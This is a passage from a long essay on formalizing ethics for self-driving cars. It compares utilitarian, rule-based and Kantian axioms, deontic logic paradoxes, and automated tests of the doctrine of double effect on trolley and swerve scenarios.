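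The "only if" half of each axiom matters for proving that an action is *permitted*, because an action is permitted if there is no obligation to avoid it. The prover can check this under act utilitarianism by comparing numbers, but under the rule-based theory it has to show that no proof of an obligation exists, which no program can do in every case.

### A pedestrian in the next lane

Suppose a pedestrian is walking in the lane the car would swerve into. The speed, the grip and the obstacle are the same as before. If the car swerves, it misses the obstacle but has a 30 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian at about 20 m/s.

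Act utilitarianism also needs numbers for harm. The invented figures used here are 100 units for hitting the pedestrian, 5 units per passenger for the crash at 11 m/s after braking, and 40 units per passenger for the crash at full speed. With two passengers, the expected harm is 80 units if the car keeps going, 10 if it brakes and 30 if it swerves. With seven passengers, the figures are 280, 35 and 30.

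The rule-based theory needs a set of duties, and two are enough here:

- **K1.** The car must not steer into a path where it might hit a person.
- **K2.** If the car cannot stop before an obstacle, it must steer around it if K1 allows that, and otherwise brake fully.

A third candidate is a passengers-first rule, under which the car ought to take the action that harms its passengers least. The table compares these axioms with E2, the principle from the original proof:

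| Ethical axioms | Clear lane | Pedestrian, two passengers | Pedestrian, seven passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2 | Swerve | No obligation | No obligation |
| Passengers first | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| Act utilitarianism | Swerve | Brake | Swerve |
| K1 and K2 | Swerve | Brake | Brake |

All four give the same answer when the lane is clear, which is why the original example seems uncontroversial. With the pedestrian present, no action is harmless, so E2 implies nothing, and the other three differ on what the car ought to do.

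With six passengers, braking and swerving would each cause 30 units of expected harm. Neither produces *more* utility than every other action, so act utilitarianism implies no obligation. Replacing ">" with "≥" in the axiom would make both actions obligatory, although the car can't do both. A better axiom would oblige the car to take one of the best actions and let it choose between them.

The utilitarian conclusion also depends heavily on perception. If the chance of hitting the pedestrian were 40 percent instead of 30, the car with seven passengers ought to brake. John Horty's dominance act utilitarianism, which uses no probabilities, would not rank the two actions, because swerving is better if the pedestrian steps aside and worse otherwise.

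In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2021) defends a position close to K1 and K2, that automated vehicles should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle unless they can do so without imposing risks on others. Lawlor argues that this holds even if one should divert the trolley in the standard case, where it then kills one person instead of five. Taken literally, a ban on imposing any risk would rule out almost every lane change. Engineers would have to replace "might hit" in K1 with a probability threshold, such as one in a million, and choosing that threshold is another moral judgment.

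### Principles that produce factual tests

K1 and K2 are simply duties that someone wrote down. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) start from more general principles and apply them to *action plans*, rules of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". For an automated car, the software's designer is the agent who has the reasons. Each principle yields a *test proposition*, a statement that must be true for the plan to be ethical, and facts about the world determine whether it is true.

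There are three principles:

- **Generalization.** The agent can rationally believe that the plan would still be possible, with its reasons still applying, if everyone with those reasons adopted it.
- **Autonomy.** The plan does not conflict with another person's ethical action plans, unless that person has given informed consent.
- **Utility.** The agent can rationally believe that no available action that satisfies the other two principles has higher total expected utility.

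For example, an ambulance might use its siren whenever this would get it to its destination sooner, even without an emergency. If every ambulance did this, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save time. The test proposition would then be false and the plan unethical. A survey of drivers could provide evidence about how they would react, but it could not supply the principle.

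Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) explain why they insist on this separation in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, an earlier version of the work. They give the example of a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded street in New York, it might have learned to jostle people instead. Purely factual premises about how people behave don't entail that anyone ought to behave that way.

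Their braking example shows how physics can decide a test. A pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. The designer has two possible plans for this situation, to brake hard or not to. The autonomy test for a plan with reasons *C* and action *A*, and another person's plan with reasons *D* and action *B*, is

◇P(*A* ∧ *B*) ∨ ◇¬P(*C* ∧ *D*)

Here ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The plans are compatible if both actions could happen, or if the reasons for them could never apply together. Under the second condition, pulling someone out of the path of a car does not conflict with that person's plan if they planned to cross only when no car was coming.

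For braking, *B* is anything the driver behind plans to do that requires being uninjured. The designer can rationally believe that the car brakes and the driver behind avoids a crash, even if this is improbable, so braking passes. For not braking, *B* is something the pedestrian plans to do. The designer cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian will be able to do it after the car hits them at speed, and the reasons for the two plans can apply together, so not braking fails. The car therefore ought to brake. Kim and colleagues point out that there is little reason to survey drivers here, because the physics of the situation decides both tests.

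But different physical values could change the result. Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s with a 10 m gap and brake equally hard, but the driver behind starts braking 0.9 s later. The rear car then hits the front car while moving about 6 m/s faster. A designer who accepts these premises cannot rationally believe that the driver behind will avoid a crash. If the crash would cause serious injury, both plans violate someone's autonomy, so braking and not braking are both forbidden. The original example avoids this result because it doesn't specify the gap or the reaction time.

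The test also treats probabilities very coarsely. In the swerve variant, the pedestrian has a 70 percent chance of escaping, so the designer can rationally believe that the pedestrian will be unharmed. Swerving therefore passes the autonomy test, which it fails under K1. If braking passes too, the utility principle applies, and under it a car with seven passengers ought to swerve.

One could object that the designer is adopting a policy for thousands of cars. If twenty of them face this situation, the chance that none hits a pedestrian is less than 0.1 percent. Kim and colleagues have a principle of *joint* autonomy for cases like a bomb thrown into a crowd, where someone will certainly suffer but it is uncertain who. That principle could rule out the swerve, but it could also rule out hard braking, since some of the many drivers following such cars will crash into them.

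A program cannot yet carry out these proofs, because Kim and colleagues borrow the notation of modal logic without defining rules of inference or a formal semantics. They suggest that software could generate the test propositions automatically and that machine learning could help evaluate them. In their earlier paper, Hooker and Kim proposed a simple artificial world in which every agent has precisely defined plans, so that a computer could do all of the ethical assessment. In a real car, people would still have to formulate the plans and supply many of the facts.

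### A logic for Kant's universal law

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) provides rules of inference and formalizes Kant's principle that one should act only on a *maxim* that one can also will as a universal law. A maxim states an action and its purpose, for example "I will make a false promise to get money for travel". The corresponding universal law is that everyone who wants money for travel makes a false promise.

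The logic contains no list of forbidden actions. Its main assumptions are about rational agents:

- Anyone who acts on a maxim does the action, wills the purpose and takes the action to be a cause of it.
- Anyone who wills something also wills whatever it entails.
- Nobody wills both a statement and its negation.
- Only someone who is alive can will anything.

To test a maxim, one assumes that the agent wills both the maxim and its universal law. If a contradiction follows, acting on the maxim is impermissible. Olson works through three cases, each of which needs ordinary facts about the world:

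| Maxim | Background facts | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to repay money, in order to travel | Someone else wants travel money. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it. People believe such promises only if nobody breaks them. | The promise does and does not bring in the money |
| Murder a rival candidate, in order to get a job and keep it securely | Someone else wants the job. The murder achieves its purpose only if nobody murders the murderer. | The murder does and does not achieve its purpose |
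| Never help anyone, in order to have leisure | Everyone wants leisure. Nobody can live without help from someone else. | The agent is and is not alive |

Impressively, moral conclusions follow here from background facts with no moral content. The logic can also distinguish a murderer with a knife from a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient because it evaluates an action together with its purpose, whereas a simple axiom against causing harm would forbid both acts.

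A problem with the first proof is that it doesn't need the universal law. If people believe promises only when *nobody* breaks them, the agent's own false promise is enough to destroy everyone's trust and produce the contradiction. In reality, people still believe promises despite occasional false ones. Olson recognizes this and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most", which could let the proof depend on what happens when false promises become common.

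The conclusions also depend on how much the agent knows. Olson's rule makes a maxim provably permissible whenever no contradiction follows, so an agent that doesn't know that anyone else wants the job could find the murder permissible. Olson adds a default that a maxim is impermissible if the logic cannot prove it permissible. This default doesn't protect against missing facts, because with fewer facts there are fewer contradictions. It would be more useful when a prover runs out of time before establishing that no contradiction exists.

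From the third case, Olson derives a duty to help someone at some point. But operators in this logic apply to an action and a purpose together, so the formula literally means that the agent ought to help someone *in order to have leisure*. Kant is unlikely to have considered that a duty of beneficence.

Olson does not discuss cars, but a similar difficulty arises with them. Take the maxim "I will swerve toward a pedestrian to keep my passengers safe". If every car did this, swerving could still keep the passengers safe, so no contradiction follows without further facts, and the maxim is permissible. If the purpose were to keep the same people safe when they are walking too, universal swerving might defeat it. The result depends on how someone describes the maxim. Olson regards this as a serious limitation, since "destroying a collection of cells" is a true description of murder that may pass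 the test. Choosing the right description may itself require moral judgment, and the logic was meant to reduce the need for that judgment.

### No agreed theory

Philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is correct, and a proof cannot resolve the disagreement, because a Kantian can reject the utilitarian's axiom. Bringsjord and Sen reply that logicians can mechanize whichever theory people select. That is a fair answer about what logicians can do, but someone still has to select the theory.

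Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by combining principles from several traditions and treating each as a necessary condition, so an action must satisfy all of them. Engineers could similarly let a car rely on conclusions that several theories share, such as swerving into a clear lane. But the theories disagree about what the car should do when it meets the pedestrian, and it still has to act.

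Another possibility is to ask the public. The Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab, has collected more than 30 million responses to dilemmas about automated cars. Kim and colleagues object that the responses reveal people's preferences, which may include prejudice against a minority. The designers can leave race out of the dilemmas, but the responses do not justify that ethical choice.

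I think the strongest argument for explicit axioms is that they let people outside the company find out whom a car's behavior favors and object before anyone gets hurt. A car with no written theory still favors some people over others when it brakes or swerves.

### Conflicting and violated duties

Suppose the engineers add a third duty to K1 and K2:

- **K3.** The car must protect its passengers from serious injury if any available action does so.

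If a crash at 11 m/s would seriously injure the passengers, K3 implies that the car ought to swerve, while K1 implies that it ought not to. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that rules out conflicting obligations, so the premises are inconsistent and the prover can derive anything from them. Removing that axiom is not enough, because the logic can still combine the two obligations into an obligation to swerve and not swerve. Since a contradiction entails every statement, it follows that the car ought to do everything, including accelerate.

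Engineers can rank duties by priority, just as K1 already takes priority over K2. *Rightful Machines* uses Kant's philosophy of law to rank duties of right, which the law may legitimately enforce, above other ethical duties. This ranking helps when only one of the conflicting duties is a duty of right, but not if the law requires carmakers to protect both pedestrians and passengers.

Numerical weights can also settle conflicts, but Hooker and Kim give an example in which they work badly. A company could please the media and raise its share price by testifying falsely against an innocent manager, who would go to prison. The manager's right not to be framed should not depend on the number of shareholders, but with weights it does. If 10,000 people each gain one unit of benefit, the manager's autonomy needs a weight of at least 10,001 to outweigh their gain, whereas a weight of 2 is enough if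 only one person gains.

Defeasible logics let a stronger duty defeat a weaker one without producing a contradiction. The reason for treating one duty as stronger still has to come from an ethical theory.

Standard deontic logic also has trouble with duties that arise after a violation. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963. A version for cars has four premises:

1. The car ought not to hit anyone.
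2. It ought to be that if the car hits nobody, it drives on.
3. If the car hits someone, it ought not to drive on.
4. The car has hit someone.

These premises are sensible together, but the first two imply that the car ought to drive on, and the last two imply that it ought not to. Rewriting the second premise as "if the car hits nobody, it ought to drive on" removes the contradiction. But with the "if" of elementary logic, the rewritten premise adds nothing, because the fourth premise makes its condition false and so already implies it.

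James Forrester's 1984 paradox of gentle murder is a problem for the rule that the swerve proof uses in its last step. Suppose the car is going to hit a pedestrian, and that if it hits one, it ought to do so at low speed. Then it ought to hit the pedestrian at low speed. Hitting someone at low speed involves hitting them, so by that rule, the car ought to hit the pedestrian.

Many logicians respond with *conditional obligation*, written O(*q* | *p*), which means that *q* ought to be the case given *p*. "Given a collision, the speed ought to be low" then no longer implies that there ought to be a collision. The prover should treat the collision as given only if no available action can avoid it. According to Olson, Singh formalized Kant's universal law in a logic of this type in 2022 and tested the formalization in the proof assistant Isabelle.

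Recording times also helps. Before the collision, the car ought to avoid it. Afterward it no longer can, and its remaining duty is to stop. Recording times does not solve Forrester's version, because the collision and its speed occur at the same moment. Since these repairs exist, the paradoxes are a weak reason to avoid deontic logic altogether, though they are still a good reason to avoid standard deontic logic in a car.

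### Would a utilitarian car finish its trip?

Act utilitarianism compares an action with every other action the agent could take. For a car taking someone to buy groceries, one alternative is to leave the passenger at the curb and drive a sick stranger to the hospital. If that produces more utility, the axiom implies that the car ought to do it.

Bringsjord and Sen adapt this from the *demandingness objection* to utilitarianism, which Bringsjord first heard from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. In the example, a magazine reader donates after seeing an advertisement explaining that a small donation would feed a starving child for a year. On the way to the grocery store, the reader meets a beggar and gives away the grocery money, then remembers that a nearby shelter needs volunteers. A consistent utilitarian may never get to do ordinary things such as cooking dinner. Bringsjord and Sen expect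 the problem to be worse for cars, because millions of connected vehicles would detect far more opportunities to do good than one person could.

The axiom also rules out heroism, in the sense of going beyond duty, because it makes the best action always obligatory. The robot that sacrificed itself for Bert in the laboratory may therefore have done only what it was obliged to do.

An obvious remedy is to apply the axiom only in emergencies and only to actions such as braking and swerving. Bringsjord and Sen call such restrictions strangely ad hoc, given how widely people use utilitarianism to guide technology. That seems too harsh, because passengers need to be able to rely on a car and a narrow rule is much easier to verify. But the engineers would need to defend the narrow rule on its own merits, since it is no longer act utilitarianism.

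A utilitarian could also reply that abandoning passengers would do more harm than good, because nobody would use cars that did so. This argument works for a policy covering all cars, but less well for a single trip, where the good done may be large and the loss of trust small.

Kim and colleagues' approach gives a more principled answer. Leaving the passenger at the curb without consent would violate autonomy, because it conflicts with the passenger's plan to reach the store. The utility principle compares only actions that satisfy the other principles, so this action is excluded from the comparison. An empty car with no trip planned would be harder to excuse.

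Bringsjord prefers a different theory, inspired by Leibniz, that separates obligatory acts from heroic ones, but the 2016 paper leaves its defense for later. The objection also matters only if carmakers adopt act utilitarianism. Bringsjord and Sen assert that carmakers would choose it first but provide little evidence. Mobileye's rules, for example, concern who is responsible for a crash and do not maximize utility.

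### Running moral rules through a prover

In the *Deathly Dilemma* exercise, the user chooses what the car should do in a scenario and writes down the reason before encoding any morality axioms. If Vampire then proves that the car should do something else, either the axioms do not express the reason correctly or the reason has consequences the user did not expect.

TPTP's *Background Axioms* provide two decisions, "straight" and "swerve", and a count of the deaths each would cause. They distinguish passengers from pedestrians and law-abiding pedestrians from law-breaking ones, and they include categories such as doctors, executives, criminals, babies, dogs and cats.

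Suppose that going straight kills three people and swerving kills one. Vampire cannot prove that the car swerves from the rule "take a decision if no other decision kills fewer people", because the active axioms do not state that these are the only two decisions. A third decision that kills nobody is still possible. The file contains the missing axiom, but it is disabled, with the comment "Cannot force a decision!" Premise F1 fills the same gap in the swerve proof.

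The user could instead write "if one decision kills fewer people than another, take it". This gives the expected answer. Suppose the user then adds "if one decision kills fewer law-abiding people than another, take it" to protect pedestrians who obey the law. Each rule seems reasonable, but they conflict if going straight kills three jaywalkers and swerving kills one law-abiding pedestrian. The first rule implies that the car swerves, and the second implies that it goes straight. Under another axiom, the car takes only one decision, so the premises are contradictory and both answers are provable.

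The exercise does not yet use operators for obligation or necessity, as TPTP's *The Encoding* notes. Its conclusions have the form "the car takes the decision to swerve", so they cannot express that the car ought to swerve but doesn't. A rival model uses scores instead of logic. It assigns values to the people and animals in each group and predicts that the user will save the group with the higher total. TPTP's *The Lessons* includes a plan to test the accuracy of these predictions with a survey. A successful test would not show that people's choices are right.

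Even with flawless morality axioms, users could get a surprising proof because the background axioms contain mistakes. For example, they classify girls as both women and children, so a rule that minimizes the deaths of "women and children" would count each girl twice and each boy once.

A second, more serious mistake is an axiom that makes a group of males equal to the number of people in it. A group of one ordinary man and a group of one boy both equal 1, so the prover may substitute one for the other. But another axiom uses the makeup of the groups to calculate how many children die. If going straight kills one man and nobody else, the axioms imply both that no children die and that one child dies.

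Any decision follows from that contradiction. Vampire might find an ordinary proof before it finds the contradiction, so the user could get sensible answers for a long time. To fix this, the author would have to represent a group's makeup separately from its size. Adjusting the morality axioms, as the exercise recommends, would not help.

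## Testing the swerve by the doctrine of double effect

With a pedestrian in the next lane, the ethical axioms in the previous section led to different conclusions about the swerve. K1 forbids steering toward a person whatever the benefit, while under act utilitarianism only the amount of harm each action causes matters. Under the *doctrine of double effect*, how the harm comes about also matters. An action with a good effect and a bad effect can be permissible if the bad one is only a side effect, even when causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong.

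The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they aim to save their own lives and use no more force than necessary. In a common modern example, one bomber pilot kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while another destroys a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die nearby. Under the doctrine, the first pilot acts wrongly, but the second pilot's act may be permissible.

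Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine in a form that a theorem prover can use. They chose it partly because, in experiments by Marc Hauser and colleagues, people's choices fit the doctrine whatever their ethical background, and because it plays a central role in many legal systems. However, *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) notes that Confucian ethics rejects it.

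In the 2017 version, an action complies with the doctrine if it meets five conditions:

- **C1.** The action is not forbidden in itself.
- **C2.** Its net benefit exceeds a positive threshold, γ.
- **C3.** The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- **C4.** The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- **C5.** If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the action.

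Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left C5 out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

### The formal conditions

The formulas belong to the deontic cognitive event calculus, the logic that ShadowProver works with:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **K**(*a*, *t*, φ) | Agent *a* knows at time *t* that φ |
| **B**(*a*, *t*, φ) | Agent *a* believes at time *t* that φ |
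| **I**(*a*, *t*, φ) | Agent *a* intends at time *t* that φ |
| **O**(*a*, *t*, σ, φ) | In situation σ, agent *a* ought at time *t* to bring about φ |
| *happens*(*e*, *t*) | Event *e* occurs at time *t* |
| *Holds*(*f*, *t*) | Fluent *f* is true at time *t* |

A *fluent* is a fact that can change over time, such as "the pedestrian is injured". The last two formulas in the table come from the event calculus.

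As in the 2019 design, one rule turns beliefs about duties into intentions. Other rules imply that an agent knows whatever it perceives, and that whatever it knows is true. These rules don't allow for a camera that mistakes a shadow for a truck, so engineers would have to enter sensor reports as beliefs instead of perceptions.

A utility function μ gives each fluent a number at each time. Good effects have positive numbers and bad effects have negative ones. Let Γ be the background axioms, which include the agent's knowledge of physics. An action α at time *t* complies with the doctrine, up to a time horizon *H*, if these conditions hold:

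| Clause | Condition |
|---|---|
| F1 | Γ does not prove that the agent ought to refrain from α |
| F2 | Γ proves that the total utility of the fluents α starts, minus that of the fluents it ends, exceeds γ when summed over every moment from *t* + 1 to *H* |
| F3a | Γ proves that the agent intends at least one good effect |
| F3b | Γ does not prove that the agent intends any bad effect |
| F4 | Γ proves that no bad effect is a means to a good effect |

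F4 needs a definition of "means". To test whether one effect is a means to a later one, the prover deletes every formula that mentions anything involved in the first effect. If the second effect no longer occurs, the first was a means to it. For example, if someone throws a stone at a window, deleting the stone leaves the window intact, so the throw was a means to breaking it. (The condition for F1 in the table follows the paper's explanation in words, because the printed formula has an extra negation.)

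F1 and F3b require that no proof exists. An action therefore passes if the prover runs out of time while looking for evidence of a bad intention, or if the engineers left out a prohibition. A cautious system would have to treat a timeout on either clause as a failure.

### Two trolleys

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the formal version on two well-known dilemmas. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot get out of the way. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can push a third person in front of the trolley, which would stop the trolley but kill that person.

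The background axioms include an obligation to save the two people, and the prover derives from it that the agent intends to save them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred to derive the obligation from more basic premises. Being dead has a utility of −1 at every moment, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5.

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating inaction | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
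| Simulating the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result | Permissible | Not permissible |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 s for both cases together. The two cases differ only in F4. Without the third person, the switched trolley still misses the other two, but in the second case nothing stops it from hitting them. For the switch, the two simulations alone took 1.7 s, about five times the time available for the swerving car to find its proof.

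The results match most people's judgments, but F2 needs some interpretation. Read literally, it counts only the fluents that the action starts or ends. Switching starts one death and ends none, because the other two people are alive before and after. The total is therefore negative, and the action should fail. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord presumably compared the simulation of the action with the simulation of inaction. By that comparison, switching results in one fewer death.

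The choice of horizon can also change the result, because F2 adds up the effects at every moment up to the horizon. Suppose the pushed person dies at moment 3, and the other two would otherwise die at moments 4 and 5, as their positions on the track suggest. With a horizon of 5, the push causes three moments of being dead and prevents three, so it fails F2. With a horizon of 6, it causes four and prevents five, so it passes.

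Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia had already tested a simpler event calculus on the trolley problem and the doctrine in 2015. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mainly add a logic that can handle intentions and beliefs without the contradictions that arise when a prover treats them as ordinary relations.

### The pedestrian as a side effect and as a means

We now consider the case where the car has seven passengers and a pedestrian is in the next lane. The 2017 logic has no probabilities, so we assume the worst case, in which a swerve will certainly hit the pedestrian. With the previous section's invented figures, swerving causes 100 units of harm and continuing straight causes 280. We set γ to 10.

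In a second case, the car cannot get around the obstacle, but it can steer into the pedestrian, whose body stops it in time and leaves the passengers unhurt. This is as artificial as the case of the pushed bystander, because a real 1,500 kg car would lose only about 1 m/s by hitting a 75 kg person. The total harm is again 100 units.

| Clause | Swerving around the obstacle | Stopping against the pedestrian |
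|---|---|---|
| F1 | Passes if no axiom forbids it | Passes if no axiom forbids it |
| F2 | Passes, because harm falls by 180 units | Passes, because harm falls by 180 units |
| F3a | Passes, because the car intends to protect its passengers | Passes for the same reason |
| F3b | Passes, because the car has no goal of hurting anyone | Passes for the same reason |
| F4 | Passes, because the swerve would work without the pedestrian | Fails, because without the pedestrian the car would hit the obstacle |

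F4 alone separates the two cases. Act utilitarianism could not distinguish them, since the same people suffer the same harm.

K1 would not distinguish the two actions either. If it is among the background axioms, both actions fail F1. The doctrine cannot override a prohibition in the axioms, so its verdict on the swerve depends on whether the engineers accept K1.

Even without K1, passing the test is a weak reason to build cars that swerve into pedestrians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a bystander at a switch has no special duty to anyone on the tracks, but a car may have duties to its passengers and to people nearby. It also asks whether drivers have accepted a risk that pedestrians on a sidewalk have not. The four formal clauses don't represent this difference, except perhaps as a prohibition under F1.

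### Building a system or checking one

Engineers can either build a logic-based system that chooses only actions that comply with the formal doctrine, or add a layer that checks an existing system's actions against it. The existing system can be of any kind, including a neural network, but it has to expose its intentions and the prohibitions it recognizes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this the *gray box requirement*, because the checker needs access to some of the system's inner workings but not all of them.

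They explain the requirement with two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but the second car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the first car complies with the doctrine, although both behave identically here. The checker could not infer this difference from the utilities, because an agent may value something without intending it. For example, most people would like to win a million dollars but do not intend to, because they know it is out of reach.

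A conventional planner's intentions are easy to find because it has an explicit goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest a simple definition of "means" for such a planner. One effect is a means to another if some action in the plan requires the first effect and a later action produces the second.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) object in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* that this definition ignores how different actions can serve different parts of a goal. Suppose a robot breaks a vase, sweeps up the pieces and then delivers a patient's medicine. Sweeping up requires a broken vase, and the delivery comes later, so the definition counts breaking the vase as a means to delivering the medicine.

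Lindner and colleagues instead delete the harmful effect from the plan and run the plan again. If the goal then fails, the harm was a means to it. When several actions produce the same effect, the checker has to try deleting it from every combination of those actions. In their example, a lamp and a candle both light a room, so deleting the light from only one makes no difference. A plan in which a harmful effect occurs 20 times has about a million combinations. They proved that this check is *co-NP-complete*, so no known method is fast for every plan. Checking that a plan is the best available, as utilitarianism requires, is generally thought to be harder still. The car would not have this problem, because a single swerve needs only one deletion.

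### Whether a planner intends anything

Treating the goal as the intention makes F3b very easy to satisfy. Under this definition, a planner whose only goal is to keep its passengers safe never intends to hit anyone, even when it plans to stop the vehicle by hitting a pedestrian. A person who carried out that plan would surely intend the collision.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention more strictly: an agent intends the outcomes that provide its reasons for acting. This corrects a definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) that could count agents as intending outcomes they cannot influence. Under the stricter definition, the car plausibly intends to hit the pedestrian in the second case, since that is why it steers there, and the action would fail F3b as well as F4.

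A system that learned to drive by trial and error may have no explicit goal and no model of what its actions cause. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a legal definition to such systems, under which an agent intends an outcome if it wants the outcome, believes its action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The reward can serve as the want, and training makes successful actions more likely. But the paper concedes that "belief" may be too strong a word for a system that does not represent what is possible.

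*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead measures intention from behavior. It uses probabilistic model checking to calculate an *intention quotient*, which places the agent's chance of causing an outcome on a scale from the lowest chance it could have achieved (0) to the highest (1). Suppose the most careful driving would never hit the pedestrian and the most aggressive would do so 90 percent of the time. If the car's own driving does so 30 percent of the time, the quotient is one third.

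That figure is not enough for F3b, because a car that swerves to save its passengers could have the same quotient as one that swerves to hit the pedestrian. Engineers would also need to vary the situation, for instance by removing the obstacle in a simulator. If the car still steers toward the pedestrian, it is not doing so to protect its passengers.

Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, deny that intentions affect permissibility in the way the doctrine claims. In their view, a bad intention shows that an agent deliberated badly, but it doesn't make an otherwise permissible action wrong. They could say that both cars were permitted to hit the dog. They may be right about this single action, but engineers still have a practical reason to care about the second car's intention, because a car that aims to hit a dog will look for other dogs to hit.

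### Where one effect ends and another begins

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants during a fire at night. Its ethical software, Juno, was a new version of HERA, a library that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel created to judge actions by several ethical principles (*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, 2017).

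The home's designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People needed the lights on to see their way out. The doctrine therefore forbade the evacuation, because a slightly bad effect was a means to a very good one.

Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating electricity use as a separate consequence of having the lights on, which would make it a side effect. But the simplified model they print also lists the lights being on as an intended effect, which counts as intending something bad, and it omits people's safety from the intended effects. Both problems need fixing before the evacuation can pass.

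The swerving car could fail in the same way on an empty road. If an engineer gave hard sideways acceleration a value of −1 because passengers dislike it, the car would be using something bad as a means to safety, and the doctrine would forbid the swerve. One remedy is to apply F4 only to grave harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that surgeons may amputate limbs to save lives, and dentists may cause pain to find a bad tooth. *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* (Nye, 2013) states the doctrine as the view that harm is harder to justify when it is a means, which would suggest a higher threshold instead of a ban.

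Dividing effects more finely can also make a terrible action pass. In the planning version of the pushed-bystander case, one fact represents the man being dead on the track. Deleting it lets the trolley continue, so the harm counts as a means. If the engineers instead use two facts, "the man is on the track" and "the man is dead", deleting only the second leaves his body in the trolley's path. The five people are still saved, so his death no longer counts as a means. The push remains forbidden in that model only because Lindner and colleagues also marked pushing as bad in itself.

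Some harms are so close to the agent's means that it seems absurd to call them side effects. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*. Warren Quinn responded by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim to serve its purpose, rather than whether the harm itself is useful. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) similarly lets HERA test whether an action treats a *person* as a means.

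Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's definition handles the two facts correctly because it deletes everything about the man, but in other cases this deletes too much. Suppose the pedestrian has just waved a truck to a stop, leaving enough room for the swerve. If the prover deletes the pedestrian, the truck keeps coming and blocks the swerve. The definition then counts the pedestrian's injury as a means, although the car benefited only from the wave.

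The definition can even forbid hard braking, which still injures the passengers in a crash but saves them from a worse one. If the engineers describe the benefit as "the passenger is alive", deleting everything about the passenger removes the benefit, so the injury looks like a means to survival. If they write "the passenger is not dead", as in the trolley simulations, the benefit remains after the deletion and the injury doesn't look like a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is imperfect when the harm and the benefit involve the same objects.

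Counting people whom the action does not affect can also change the result. The planning version requires the final state to have a positive total value, and it counts survival as good. Killing two people to save one gives 1 − 2 = −1, which fails. Adding two onlookers who were never in danger raises the total to 1, which satisfies this requirement. Comparing each action with inaction would correct this, because the onlookers would cancel out.

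*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises the broader concern that people have to write HERA's causal models in advance and the agent cannot revise them when circumstances change. For a car, this means someone has to decide before the trip which effects are separate, including in situations nobody has thought of.

### Several permitted actions, or none

The doctrine determines which actions are permissible, not which one the car should take. With seven passengers, staying on course causes 280 units of harm, swerving into the pedestrian causes 100 and braking causes 35. Compared with staying on course, both swerving and braking pass F2. If both also pass the other clauses, the car may swerve, even though swerving causes almost three times as much harm as braking.

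Some versions of the doctrine exclude this. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* requires agents to avoid the bad effect if they can achieve the good one without it, and the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that agents must accept some extra risk themselves to reduce the harm they cause to others. A simple addition would be a rule to choose the least harmful permitted action, which here is braking.

In the original variant, the swerve has a 30 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian, so its expected harm is 30 units, compared with 35 from braking. Minimizing total harm would favor the swerve, but Walzer's stricter requirement could still favor braking, because the passengers would then bear the risk of their own trip.

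The answer also depends on the baseline. If F2 compared the certain collision with braking instead of with keeping going, the swerve would fail. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise defines an agent's expected harm relative to a baseline decision, and calculates it from the agent's own internal model. A car with a poor model could therefore pass a harm test that it would fail with accurate information.

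If no action passes, the doctrine provides no guidance, but the car still has to do something. More fundamentally, critics argue that the requirement of a sufficient benefit is too vague, and that once someone explains why a particular harm is justified, the doctrine adds nothing to that explanation. The formal version makes the requirement explicit as a number, γ, but engineers still have to justify its value.

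### Triple effect and self-sacrifice

The doctrine also forbids some actions that many people accept. In one trolley case, the side track loops back toward the people in danger, so switching saves them only because the trolley hits someone on the loop. Frances Kamm's *doctrine of triple effect* can allow switching here, since it permits an agent to act *because* a harm will occur, as long as the agent does not intend the harm.

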